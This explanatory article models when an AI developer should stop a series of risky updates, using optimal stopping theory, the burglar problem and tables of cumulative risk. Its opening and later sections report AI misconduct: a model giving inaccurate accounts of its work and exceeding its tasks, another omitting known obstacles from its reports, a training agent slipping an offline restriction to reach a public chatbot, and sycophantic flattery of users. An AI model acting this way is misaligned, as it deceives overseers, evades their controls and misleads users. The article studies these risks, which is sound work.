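# When to stop a series of risky AI updates: optimal stopping when some updates cause harm

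## The decision: one more update, or stop

An AI developer improves a system through a series of updates, such as further training, changes to the surrounding code or the release of a new version. Most updates add value, but some do damage, and a bad enough one could wipe out everything the earlier ones gained and cause further harm. Deciding when to end the series is a problem in optimal stopping, the part of probability theory that deals with choosing when to act if the results of waiting are uncertain. The usual method is to compare the average gain from the next update with the average loss, and to stop once the gain no longer exceeds the loss.

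OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in September 2026. It already had a working flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that was a success by the company's own measurements. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

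OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The new model was less prone to "model laziness", a tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. OpenAI shelved it and kept the existing model. Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI rated that version about level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how far a model acts as people intend) but found it more likely to leave out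 known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to safety documentation that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

At each step, the developer can keep the current model, whose value is known, or apply another update that would probably improve it but might do damage.

### Terms and symbols

An *update* is one attempt to improve the AI system: a training run, a change that the system makes to itself, or a new deployed version. A *harmful update* does damage instead of adding value. Real updates often do some of both, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, and the simplest approach is to classify each one by its net effect. Six quantities describe the choice. One is the probability p, and the other five are amounts of value on a common scale, which can be money or something else the developer cares about.

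| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the probability that the next update is harmful, given that none so far has ended the process |
| g | the average gain in value from a successful update |
| V | the value built up by the updates so far, which the developer keeps by stopping now |
| L | the loss from a harmful update after which development can go on |
| H | what a ruinous update destroys beyond V, including things that existed before the project or belong to others |
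| c | the cost of making one attempt, whether or not it succeeds |

An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, gives an idea of L. In late April 2025 OpenAI released a version that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished the rollout on a Friday, could see by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. L includes any harm users suffered in those days. OpenAI still had the earlier model and could go on improving it.

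A *ruinous* update ends the series and destroys V, and it may destroy much else. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a risk analysis, describes an extreme case in which an AI improves itself step by step, gains a decisive advantage over humans and causes a global catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Nearly all of that loss is H, since the developer's own product is a tiny part of it.

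### A single decision in numbers

The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Take an update that adds 1 with probability 98 percent and loses 10 with probability 2 percent, and suppose the attempt itself costs nothing. Its expected value is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78.

If the developer can recover from the harm, the expected value of one more update is (1 − p)g − pL − c.

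No single update ever returns 0.78. The figure describes an average: in a hundred separate decisions with these odds, a developer would on average collect 98 gains of 1 and suffer two losses of 10, and so end up 78 ahead. Somebody who judges choices by expected value makes this update, since stopping adds nothing. (Whether an average is the right guide when one of the outcomes is irreversible is a matter of dispute.)

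The answer is fairly robust to a wrong estimate of p. If the true probability of harm is 4 percent, twice the assumed figure, the update is still worth 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56. The expected value falls to zero only when the probability reaches one in eleven, about 9 percent. An error in L can matter just as much, and L is often harder to estimate because the developer has to put a figure on damage it has not yet seen.

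### Why a series is different

Repeating the calculation a hundred times works only if every decision resembles the one before. In a series of updates to one system, the decisions differ in several ways.

The most important reason to stop is that the value at stake grows. When a harmful update is ruinous, the developer loses V + H, and V is larger after every success. Suppose g stays at 1 and p at 2 percent, and H and c are zero. The next update's expected value is then 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 when V is 10, 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 when V is 40, and 0.98 − 1.20 = −0.22 when V is 60. It falls only because the developer has more to lose, since the update's risk and gain stay the same. It reaches zero when V is 49, which is the *stopping point*. On these assumptions, a long run of successes is a reason to become more careful, even if the developer has learned nothing bad about its methods.

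The probabilities may also change between updates: p can fall as the developer gets better at finding faults, or rise as the system becomes more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any goal defined by outcomes leads to catastrophe once the system pursuing it is capable enough. It also gives conditions under which limiting capability averts the catastrophe and still yields valuable results. If those conditions held in practice, a developer that stopped in time would keep valuable results, while continuing would raise p. It is unclear whether they do hold, because developers often deploy models with frozen parameters, which do not explicitly optimise an objective while in use. The paper leaves the safety of such systems to future work.

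A rising p also shifts the danger toward later updates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast to develop AI, using the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of progress given that none has happened yet. Its scenario assumes that the hazard grows ninefold with each unit of capability, a rate nobody has measured. Three quarters of the hazard accumulated over one such unit would then fall in the second half, so getting through the first half without a catastrophe would be rather weak evidence that the second half is safe.

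Past results still matter because a developer does not know p and has to estimate it. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes a medical version of this problem, called the one-armed bandit. A doctor treats patients one after another, choosing between a standard treatment with a known cure rate and a new one whose cure rate is unknown. Each result with the new treatment changes the doctor's estimate of its cure rate. Once switching to the standard treatment is the best choice, it remains the best choice for every later patient, so the doctor only has to decide when to stop experimenting.

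A developer making updates of uncertain safety is in a similar position, with the existing model in place of the standard treatment. An update with a slightly negative expected value can be worth making if a clean result would show that later updates are safer than the developer feared. The comparison does not hold for ruinous harm, because a doctor can use what a failed treatment teaches on the remaining patients, whereas a developer has no decisions left to make after a ruinous update.

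### Optimal stopping and the secretary problem

Optimal stopping theory studies how to use observations that arrive one at a time to decide when to act, so as to maximise expected reward or minimise expected loss. It grew out of Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on sequential analysis, where an investigator running a statistical test decides after each observation whether to draw a conclusion or collect more data. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick gave such problems a Bayesian treatment in 1948, and in 1952 Snell extended the theory to stopping problems that involve no statistical test.

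*Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem as a sequence of random observations, whose joint probability distribution the decision-maker knows, and a reward for stopping at each stage. Here the observations are the outcomes of the updates, and the reward is the value held at that stage minus the cost of the attempts so far. Knowing the distribution is a strong requirement. A developer unsure of p can meet it only by also assigning probabilities to the possible values of p.

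A *stopping rule* is a plan that specifies, at every stage and for every possible history, whether to stop or continue, using only what has happened so far. "Stop after twenty updates", "stop when V reaches 40" and "stop after the first harmful update" are all stopping rules. "Stop just before the first ruinous update" is not, because following it requires knowledge of the future.

The secretary problem, the best-known problem in optimal stopping, is a poor guide to this decision. As Ferguson (1989) describes it in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order, can rank those seen so far, cannot recall anyone already rejected, and gains only by hiring the very best. When there are many applicants, the best rule is to reject about the first 37 percent and then hire the next one who beats all the earlier ones. This rule finds the best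 applicant about 37 percent of the time.

The employer risks missing the best applicant, by settling too early or by passing over the right person, whereas a developer risks losing what it already has. The employer loses the present applicant every time it continues, while the developer usually loses only c and occasionally loses everything. A good model is still worth V even if it falls short of the best possible one, but the employer gets no payoff from hiring the second-best applicant. The developer also doesn't know the total number of updates, so it can't calculate 37 percent of them, and it has no reason to spend an opening stretch only looking.

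Other problems in the textbook come closer. Someone selling a house receives offers one at a time and pays a fixed amount to wait for each. In one variant, the seller can accept an earlier offer. A developer that could always return to its best version so far, with no harm done in the meantime, would be in that seller's position and would risk only c. A problem credited to Haggstrom (1966) matches the case of ruinous harm. A burglar wants to retire with the largest expected fortune. Each burglary adds to his fortune but carries the same chance of arrest, and if he is caught, he loses everything and has to retire.

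### What counts as one update

AI development has no unit as obvious as a burglary, and the candidates differ enormously in size. One of the smallest is a single adjustment within reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model's answers scored and shifts the model toward those that score well. Developers often stop this training early and then freeze the result, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* notes, so even a single run includes a stopping decision. For a system that rewrites itself, the unit could be one self-modification. More commonly the unit is a release, which usually bundles several changes. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, many of which combined minor adjustments that the company had tested separately.

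Even if updates are counted by release, the count depends on which releases are included. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI launched or refreshed GPT-6 models on at least six dates, according to its announcements, its list of releases and Bloomberg's report. One of these was a refresh of two smaller models, for which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) provides a full set of safety tests. OpenAI replaced its flagship model once in the same period.

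Both p and g depend on what counts as one update, so an estimate of p is meaningless unless the unit is known. Suppose a developer could split an update with g = 1 and p = 2 percent into ten equal parts. If the risk divides as the gain does, each part has a gain of 0.1 and a probability of harm of about 0.2 percent. The total risk is still about 2 percent, and the developer only gains more points at which to stop. But every release may carry its own risk, whatever its size, because each is a new chance to make a mistake. If each part still has p = 2 percent, the chance that at least one of the ten causes harm is about 18 percent, for the same total gain of 1.

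Smaller steps may be safer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the working assumption that ordinary scaling will not produce a large, discontinuous jump in capability. This still allows for rare surprises and sudden gains in some narrow skill. The paper also argues for deploying in stages, since users are likely to discover capabilities that the company missed.

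In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused harm in combination. The p of a bundle can therefore be higher than its parts would suggest. OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Releasing the changes one at a time might not have prevented the harm, which could still have appeared with the last change, but it would have shown the developer which change triggered it.

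The unit also includes testing, which links p to c. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* includes a problem about proofreading, in which each reading costs money and catches some of the remaining misprints, while every misprint that reaches the printer costs more. The same problem describes testing software for bugs before sale. A developer faces a similar, smaller stopping problem within every update, because another round of tests raises c and, if the tests are effective, lowers p.

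Some of the risk does not depend on the number of updates, because a system already in use can do harm even in a month without updates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* attributes half of the hazard in its scenario to the steps toward greater capability and half to the state of the model itself.

Harm can also come before release. According to Mint, on 20 September 2026 an agent that OpenAI was training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A developer that counted only deployed versions as updates would record no risk from this run.

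## The stopping point when one harmful update ends everything

The burglar problem is an exact model of a series in which one harmful update destroys everything gained so far. Each burglary corresponds to an update, g is the average haul, and p is the probability of arrest.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of Ferguson's textbook, solves the problem. The solution assumes that the burglar knows p and g, that neither changes, and that the size of a haul has nothing to do with the risk of arrest. Suppose also that H and c are zero, so that ruin costs the developer V and nothing more, and an attempt is free. (In the textbook's original exercise, an arrest costs the burglar his earlier savings as well, and *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1* includes them in his payoff. Savings of that kind belong to H.)

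### When another update pays

A developer holding V can stop now and keep V. If it makes exactly one more update and then stops, it ends up with V + g on average if the update succeeds, which has probability 1 − p, and with nothing if the update is ruinous. The expected value of that plan is (1 − p)(V + g), so another update pays when

(1 − p)(V + g) > V.

Multiplying out the left side gives V − pV + (1 − p)g. Subtracting V from both sides and moving pV to the right leaves

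(1 − p)g > pV.

The left side is the *marginal benefit*, the expected gain from one more update. The right side is the *marginal cost*, the expected loss from one more update. The marginal benefit is the same at every stage, while the marginal cost grows with V. They are equal at the stopping point,

V = (1 − p)g/p.

In Ferguson's chapter, β is the probability that a burglary succeeds and μ is the average haul, and the burglar retires once his total is at least βμ/(1 − β). This is the same formula, with β = 1 − p and μ = g. *An Elementary Method for the Explicit Solution of Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems* (Christensen and Irle, 2017) also derives it, but uses p for the probability of success rather than failure.

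The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds in favour of success. If p is 2 percent, the odds are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1, and the developer should stop once V is 49 times the average gain from a successful update. Equivalently, it should stop once the next success would raise V by no more than one part in 49, or about 2 percent. This second version is often easier to apply because it only requires comparing the percentage the next success would add to the total with the percentage chance that the next update destroys it.

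When every update brings the same gain g, the size of g doesn't affect how many updates the developer should make. Doubling g doubles the value at which the developer should stop, but it also doubles how much each update adds.

Ferguson's chapter also shows that the risk of arrest works like a discount. The burglar can't influence whether the police catch him, so he can replace the uncertain loss with its average and treat his total as shrinking by a fixed percentage with every burglary. In the AI case, a 2 percent chance of losing everything has the same effect on the decision as a certain loss of 2 percent of the total at each update. That loss is trivial when V is small, but once V reaches 49, it cancels the whole of the next gain.

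### Why looking one step ahead is enough

This derivation compared stopping now with making exactly one more update and then stopping. Under the *one-step look-ahead rule*, the developer stops as soon as the first option is at least as good as the second. The rule leaves out other options, such as making five more updates and then stopping, which might be worthwhile even if a single update is not.

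The rule gives the wrong answer for some series. Suppose p is 2 percent, V is 60, and the next update would add only 1 but would make possible another that adds 20. For instance, rebuilding the training software might barely improve the current model but make the next training run much more productive. Stopping after the first update has an expected value of 0.98 × 61 = 59.8, slightly less than the 60 the developer already has. Making both updates has an expected value of 0.98 × 0.98 × 81 = 77.8. A developer looking only one step ahead would stop now and give up almost 18 in expected value.

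Lehrer and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, describe the general pattern. It can be rational to continue when the marginal benefit is below the marginal cost, because accepting an expected loss now may lead to a position where the marginal benefit is higher again. If the marginal benefit can never recover, this reason for continuing no longer applies.

Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, named this condition the *monotone case*. A stopping problem is monotone if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it also favours stopping at every later stage, whatever happens in between. *Optimal selling time with evolving private information* (2021) states the same condition in terms of positions, requiring that waiting never lead from a position where the rule stops to one where it continues.

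The burglar problem meets the condition. The expected gain from one more update stays at (1 − p)g, while the expected loss, pV, can only rise as successes accumulate. After an arrest there are no more decisions to make. So once V has passed the stopping point, no later success can make another update worthwhile.

The proof that the one-step rule is then the best possible rule works backward from the last update. Suppose the developer can make at most 100 updates, and V has already passed the stopping point. At the decision about the hundredth update, only one update remains, so the one-step comparison covers every option, and it shows that stopping is better. If the developer instead faces the decision about the ninety-ninth update, makes it and succeeds, stopping is then best, as the previous step showed. Continuing is therefore worth exactly as much as making one update and then stopping,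 so the one-step comparison again covers every option. The same reasoning applies to the ninety-eighth update, and so on back to the present.

When the comparison favours continuing, the one-step rule needs no special condition to be right, because making one more update and then stopping is already better than stopping now. The rule can therefore err only by ending a series too early, as in the example with the rebuilt software. Chow and Robbins called the stopping time it produces "conservative".

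The developer also doesn't need to know how many updates it will be able to make. Christensen and Irle point out that in the monotone case the same rule is optimal for every time limit. With p at 2 percent and equal gains, a developer with money for 30 updates should make all 30, and one with money for 200 should stop after 49. In most stopping problems, the threshold depends on how many chances are left.

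A series with no fixed end needs an extra condition, because the proof has no last decision to start from. Ferguson's chapter illustrates how the one-step rule can fail without it, using an example that amounts to a gambler in debt. He owes slightly less than 1, and each toss of a fair coin either cancels the debt or slightly more than doubles it. A single toss always slightly increases his expected debt, so under the one-step rule he never tosses. Yet he is certain to clear the debt if he keeps tossing until the coin cancels it.

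The gambler's plan works only if he can run up a debt of any size and toss as many times as he needs. With any limit on the number of tosses, the plan is slightly worse than not playing. The chapter's condition rules out such cases by requiring that the best result with a limit approach the best result without one as the limit grows. The burglar problem meets this condition because the burglar's payoff is never below zero and never above what he collects before his first arrest, an amount that is finite on average. With p at 2 percent, there are on average 49 successes before the first failure.

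### Where the condition fails

Small changes to the burglar problem can make it non-monotone. The proof requires that gains are never negative. If an update can reduce V without ending the series, V may fall back below the stopping point, and a developer that had reason to stop would then have reason to continue. Ferguson shows by another method that the best plan is still to stop once V reaches a certain level, but the one-step comparison no longer gives that level.

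Christensen and Irle give another example, a gang of two burglars who have to retire at the same time. Suppose that each burglar takes 1 on average per burglary, faces a 2 percent risk of arrest each time, and loses only his own money if arrested. While both are free, the one-step rule has them retire once their combined total is 98. Say one holds 80 and the other 18. If they continue anyway and the police catch the richer one, the other has about 19, far below his own stopping point of 49, so the rule that favoured stopping now favours continuing. A developer that improves two separate systems on a single schedule would be in the same position. If the gang loses everything when either burglar is arrested, the problem is the same as for a single burglar with the combined takings, and the one-step rule holds again.

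Uncertainty about the odds can have a similar effect, because a run of good results may raise the expected benefit of the next attempt. Lehrer and Li show this for a firm that tries successive versions of a product and keeps the best one so far. If the firm knows how good new versions tend to be, the problem is monotone, because a better current version leaves less room for improvement. If the firm has to learn this, an unexpectedly good version can make further attempts look more attractive.

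### An example with 49 updates

With g = 1 and p = 2 percent, the stopping point is again 49. If every success adds exactly 1, the developer should stop after 49 successful updates.

A plan to make n updates and then stop succeeds only if all n succeed, which has probability 0.98ⁿ. With 49 updates, the developer has a 37 percent chance of ending with 49 and a 63 percent chance of ending with nothing, so the expected value is 49 × 0.372, or about 18.2.

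| Updates planned | Probability that all succeed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 67% | 13.4 |
| 30 | 55% | 16.4 |
| 40 | 45% | 17.8 |
| 49 | 37% | 18.2 |
| 50 | 36% | 18.2 |
| 60 | 30% | 17.9 |
| 100 | 13% | 13.3 |

The plans for 49 and 50 updates have the same expected value. Going from 49 to 50 multiplies the probability of success by 0.98 and the final total by 50/49, and 0.98 × 50/49 is 1. The marginal condition also gives a tie. When V is 49, one more update has an expected gain of 0.98 and an expected loss of 0.02 × 49, which is also 0.98. The one-step rule stops at a tie, but the developer could equally well make one more update.

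A tie between stopping and continuing for one more step is harmless only because the problem is monotone. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) studies problems in which the aim is to stop at the last success in a sequence. It includes a non-monotone example where the two choices are tied, but continuing is strictly better once later options are counted.

The table also shows that expected value changes little near its peak. A plan for 40 updates has an expected value only 2 percent below the best plan's, and it raises the probability of keeping everything from 37 to 45 percent. The trade-off looks starker for a developer that has already made 40 successful updates. It can stop with 40, or try to reach 49 with an 83 percent chance of success, which has an expected value of 0.834 × 49, or about 40.9. Continuing means a 17 percent risk of losing everything for an average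 gain of less than 1. Judged by expected value, the developer should still continue, but if it stopped at 40, out of caution or because it had slightly misjudged p, it would give up very little by that measure.

In the burglar problem itself, the gains vary in size, so the developer should stop when V reaches a certain value rather than after a set number of updates. A developer whose first ten updates bring in a total of 49 should stop after ten, and one with a string of disappointing updates should make more than 49 updates. This rule is slightly better than a fixed plan. If the gains still average 1 but follow an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones rare, the expected value of following the rule is about 18.4, compared with 18.2 for a fixed plan of 49 updates.

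### Why the cumulative risk is about 63 percent

The *cumulative risk* is the probability that at least one ruinous update occurs over the whole series. In the example it is 63 percent. If the developer halves p to 1 percent, the cumulative risk is still 63 percent, because the stopping point moves to 0.99/0.01 = 99 updates and the probability that all 99 succeed is again 37 percent.

| p | Updates before stopping | Cumulative risk | Expected value |
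|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 61% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 19 | 62% | 7.2 |
| 2% | 49 | 63% | 18.2 |
| 1% | 99 | 63% | 36.6 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 63% | 368 |

The reason is that the number of updates grows as fast as p shrinks. The developer makes (1 − p)/p updates, each with probability p of ruin. Multiplying the two gives 1 − p, which for small p is close to 1. If ruin did not end the series, a run of this length would contain about one ruinous update on average. When many small, independent risks add up to an average of one event, the probability that no event occurs is close to 1/e, or 36.8 percent, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The cumulative risk therefore approaches 63.2 percent as p becomes small. (The 37 percent in the secretary problem is also 1/e.)

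If gains are constant and the developer follows the rule, making each update safer does not make the whole series safer. Halving p from 2 to 1 percent doubles the expected value, from 18.2 to 36.6, but the developer also makes more updates, so the cumulative risk stays about the same. To reduce that risk, the developer would have to stop before the rule's stopping point. If it halved p and still stopped after 49 updates, the cumulative risk would fall to 39 percent and the expected value would rise to about 29.9 rather than 36.6.

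A 63 percent chance of ruin would be absurd to accept for most projects, but the developer accepts it here for two reasons. First, it decides on one update at a time. After 48 successes, it has already survived the risk of the first 48 updates and is deciding only whether to take another 2 percent risk. Second, the calculation assumes that H is zero, so ruin only puts the developer back where it started. Before the first update it has nothing to lose, and a 37 percent chance of 49 is better than a certainty of zero. Any harm beyond V would lower the stopping point.

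Never stopping is worse still. If p stays constant, a series that continues indefinitely is certain to end in ruin, however small p is. The same problem arises in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), which models an AI system that proposes changes to itself. A safety check accepts or rejects each change, with some probability of letting an unsafe one through. The paper requires these probabilities to add up to a finite total over the endless series, so that the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. A constant 2 percent fails because the sum grows without limit, so the probability has to shrink toward zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. The paper also requires the check to accept infinitely many improvements, and it proves that in some circumstances no check can meet both requirements, so either unsafe changes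 accumulate or the system stops improving.

### When gains diminish

Constant gains are a special case. If the developer makes the most valuable improvements first, later updates will add less. Suppose p is again 2 percent, the first successful update adds 10, and each later one adds 90 percent as much as the one before, so the gains are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on. The total never exceeds 100, however many updates the developer makes.

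The marginal condition is the same as before, except that g is now the gain from the next successful update. Here is the calculation around the stopping point.

| Successful updates so far | V | Next gain | Marginal benefit | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 81.5 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
| 17 | 83.3 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| 18 | 85.0 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.70 |

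The 17th update is the last one that raises the expected value. The probability that all 17 succeed is 71 percent, so the cumulative risk is about 29 percent, less than half of what it was with constant gains. The expected value of the plan is 0.709 × 83.3, or about 59.1. A developer that overlooked the decline in gains and continued to 49 updates would reduce the expected value to 36.9, because the last 32 updates add only 16 to the total gain while the chance of keeping it falls from 71 to 37 percent.

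The one-step rule is still optimal. With constant gains, the marginal cost rises toward a fixed marginal benefit. Here the benefit falls as the cost rises, so the two cross sooner and then only move further apart. An exercise in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* covers both cases. It uses the ratio of the value after n updates to the value after n + 1. If this ratio approaches 1 without ever falling as n increases, the problem is monotone and the one-step rule is optimal. If gains stay in proportion to V, the ratio never approaches 1, and the marginal cost may never catch up with the marginal benefit.

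Diminishing gains lower the accepted risk because the developer stops sooner. With p at 2 percent, the developer stops once the next success would add no more than 1/49 of V. If all gains are equal, the next gain after n updates is V/n, so the developer stops after 49 updates. If gains shrink, the next gain is smaller than the average of those before it, and therefore less than V/n, so the developer stops after fewer updates. Each update still carries a 2 percent risk, so fewer updates mean a lower cumulative risk. For small p, a developer following the rule therefore accepts a cumulative risk of at most about 63 percent, as long as gains never increase and H is zero.

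How far below 63 percent the risk falls depends on how quickly the gains shrink. The size of the first gain makes no difference.

| Each gain as a share of the last | Updates before stopping | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49 | 63% |
| 99% | 40 | 55% |
| 90% | 17 | 29% |
| 50% | 5 | 10% |

All four rows have the same p. A developer that knew the risk of each update exactly could still be badly wrong about when to stop if it misjudged how fast its gains were falling. These are gains in value, which may not follow test scores. If a model already does nearly everything its users need, another five points on a benchmark may be worth much less than the previous five, even if they were just as hard to achieve.

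With diminishing gains, safer updates lead to a safer series. If p falls from 2 to 1 percent in the example where each gain is 90 percent of the last, the developer stops after 23 updates instead of 17, and the cumulative risk falls from 29 to 21 percent. If p is 0.1 percent, it stops after 44 updates, with a cumulative risk of about 4 percent. Lowering p adds far fewer updates than it does with constant gains, because after 23 successes the developer already has 91 of the 100 it could ever gain.

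## How the kind of harm changes the stopping point

The stopping point of 49 depends on how much loss a harmful update causes. So far, that loss has been exactly V. Many harmful updates cause much less, because the developer withdraws the faulty version and carries on, and a few could cause much more.

### Harm the developer can recover from

If the developer can go back to its earlier version after a harmful update, at a cost of L, another update pays when

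(1 − p)g > pL + c.

V does not affect the decision, because the developer keeps it whether the update succeeds or fails. If the other quantities are constant, every decision is the same, so the developer should either continue for as long as it can or never start. With g = 1, p = 2 percent and c = 0, it should continue if L is below 49 and never start if L is above 49. If L is 10, the developer should continue even though a series of 100 updates has an 87 percent chance of including at least one harmful update, because the expected value already accounts for that damage.

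Such a series ends only when something changes, most likely the gains. In the earlier example where gains start at 10 and shrink by a tenth each time, a developer that risks losing V stops after 17 successes, while one that risks a fixed loss of 10 stops after 37. L can also change, since a faulty model probably does more damage with a hundred million users than with ten thousand. If L rises along with V, each success again gives the developer more reason to stop.

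### Ruin that reaches beyond the project

When a harmful update ends the series and destroys only V, the rule is to continue while (1 − p)g exceeds pV + c, which is the burglar's rule with the cost of the attempt added. But ruin may also destroy things the project did not create. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* measures catastrophe against the value people had before they deployed any AI. In one of its examples, a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the company still has the grid as its staff ran it before. Here V is the value the agent's improvements have added, and H includes the working grid.

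Ruin now costs V + H instead of V, so the developer should continue while

(1 − p)g > p(V + H) + c.

The stopping point is therefore ((1 − p)g − c)/p − H. In the running example it is 49 − H, as if the developer had started with H successful updates already made.

| H | Updates before stopping | Cumulative risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 63% | 18.2 |
| 10 | 39 | 55% | 12.3 |
| 30 | 19 | 32% | 3.4 |
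| 40 | 9 | 17% | 0.9 |
| 49 or more | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the last row, the best choice is to make no updates, though when H is exactly 49, making one update has the same expected value as making none. Ignoring H can be worse than making no updates. If H is 30 and the developer makes 49 updates, the expected value is −0.6.

Making each update safer can now raise the cumulative risk. With H at 30, halving p from 2 to 1 percent moves the stopping point from 19 updates to 69, and the cumulative risk rises from 32 to 50 percent. The expected value also rises, from 3.4 to 19.5, so a developer that follows the rule would accept the higher risk, but if H belongs to someone else, they might not.

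H may also grow during the series, since a more capable system can do more damage. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which models an economy gradually adopting a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. They find that if the possible damage is large, the best pace of adoption is generally slower when the technology's capability grows faster. This is because the possible damage also grows faster, and because a short delay sacrifices relatively little when the long-run benefits are so large. In the running example, if H is always twice V, the developer stops after 17 updates.

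### The break-even probability

The same inequality can be solved for p. Another update pays if p is below

(g − c)/(V + H + g).

With g = 1, c = 0 and H = 30, this break-even probability is 1/31, or 3.2 percent, before the first update and 2 percent after 19 successes. A developer with only a rough idea of p may find this form easier to use. If every plausible value of p lies between 0.1 and 1 percent and the break-even probability is 2 percent, the developer can go ahead without a more precise estimate. If H is a million times g, even the first update is worthwhile only if its chance of ruin is below about one in a million.

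For recoverable harm, the break-even probability is (g − c)/(L + g), which stays the same as V grows, so a fixed limit on risk is suitable. Under *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for safeguarding self-improving AI systems, the system should issue a warning and consider pausing once the estimated risk of losing earlier performance passes a fixed threshold. For ruinous harm, a threshold that was right at the start would be too loose after a run of successes.

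### Testing before release

When a test catches a ruinous update, the only loss is the wasted attempt. Suppose tests catch a share s of harmful updates and wrongly reject a share f of good ones. Each attempt then has four possible outcomes, shown here with p = 2 percent, s = 90 percent and f = 20 percent.

| Outcome | Probability | In the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good update, accepted | (1 − p)(1 − f) | 78.4% | gain of g |
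| Good update, rejected | (1 − p)f | 19.6% | none |
| Harmful update, caught | ps | 1.8% | none |
| Harmful update, missed | p(1 − s) | 0.2% | loss of V + H |

The developer pays c in every row, so it should continue while

(1 − p)(1 − f)g > p(1 − s)(V + H) + c.

With H and c at zero, the stopping point is 0.784/0.002 = 392, eight times what it was without tests. The factor of eight is (1 − f)/(1 − s), the share of good updates that pass the test divided by the share of harmful updates that pass. A test that rejects good and harmful updates equally often does not change the stopping point, and if the test costs anything, using it leaves the developer worse off.

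Tests can also make a series worth starting. With H at 49, a developer without tests should not make even one update, but a developer with tests can continue until V reaches 392 − 49 = 343. If the developer follows the rule to the end, testing allows more updates but does not make the series safer. With H at zero, V takes about 500 attempts on average to reach 392, and the cumulative risk is again about 63 percent. If the developer used the same tests but stopped when V reached 49, the risk would be 12 percent.

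These results depend heavily on s, the share of harmful updates that the tests catch. If the tests catch only half, the right stopping point is 78, and a developer that aims for 392 has less than a 1 percent chance of getting there. There are several reasons s might be lower than it looks.

Some updates pass a test by luck, and a developer that tries many changes and keeps whatever scores higher will collect the lucky ones. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) demonstrated this with small language models whose instructions were revised over many rounds, each time judged on the same 40 problems. In runs where no real improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any change that raised the score still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On fresh problems, between 72 and 100 percent of those changes brought no improvement, and the most fragile model ended up 4.9 points worse. *Self-Evolving Agents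 with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) notes that a system that proposes its own changes may also exploit whatever weakness remains in the test, and that each accepted change alters the conditions under which the system is judged.

A developer also can't choose s and f independently, because a stricter test rejects more good updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* analyzes this tradeoff for tests that classify changes as safe or unsafe by their measurable features. In its simplest case, the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the distance between the curves determines which combinations of s and f are possible. Catching 90 percent of harmful updates while rejecting only 20 percent of good ones requires a distance of about 2.1 standard deviations. The table shows progressively stricter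 tests at that distance, with c = 0.1 per attempt.

| Harmful updates caught (s) | Good updates rejected (f) | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 342 |
| 99% | 58% | about 1,560 |
| 99.9% | 83% | about 3,170 |
| 99.99% | 94% | never start |

A stricter test helps up to a point, but in the last row so few good updates pass that their gains no longer cover the cost of the attempts. Real distances may also be far smaller than 2.1. The paper reports values between 0.06 and 0.09 for three systems, and at 0.09 a test that catches 90 percent of unsafe changes also rejects about 88 percent of safe ones. If attempts cost nothing, that test would raise the stopping point only from 49 to 57.

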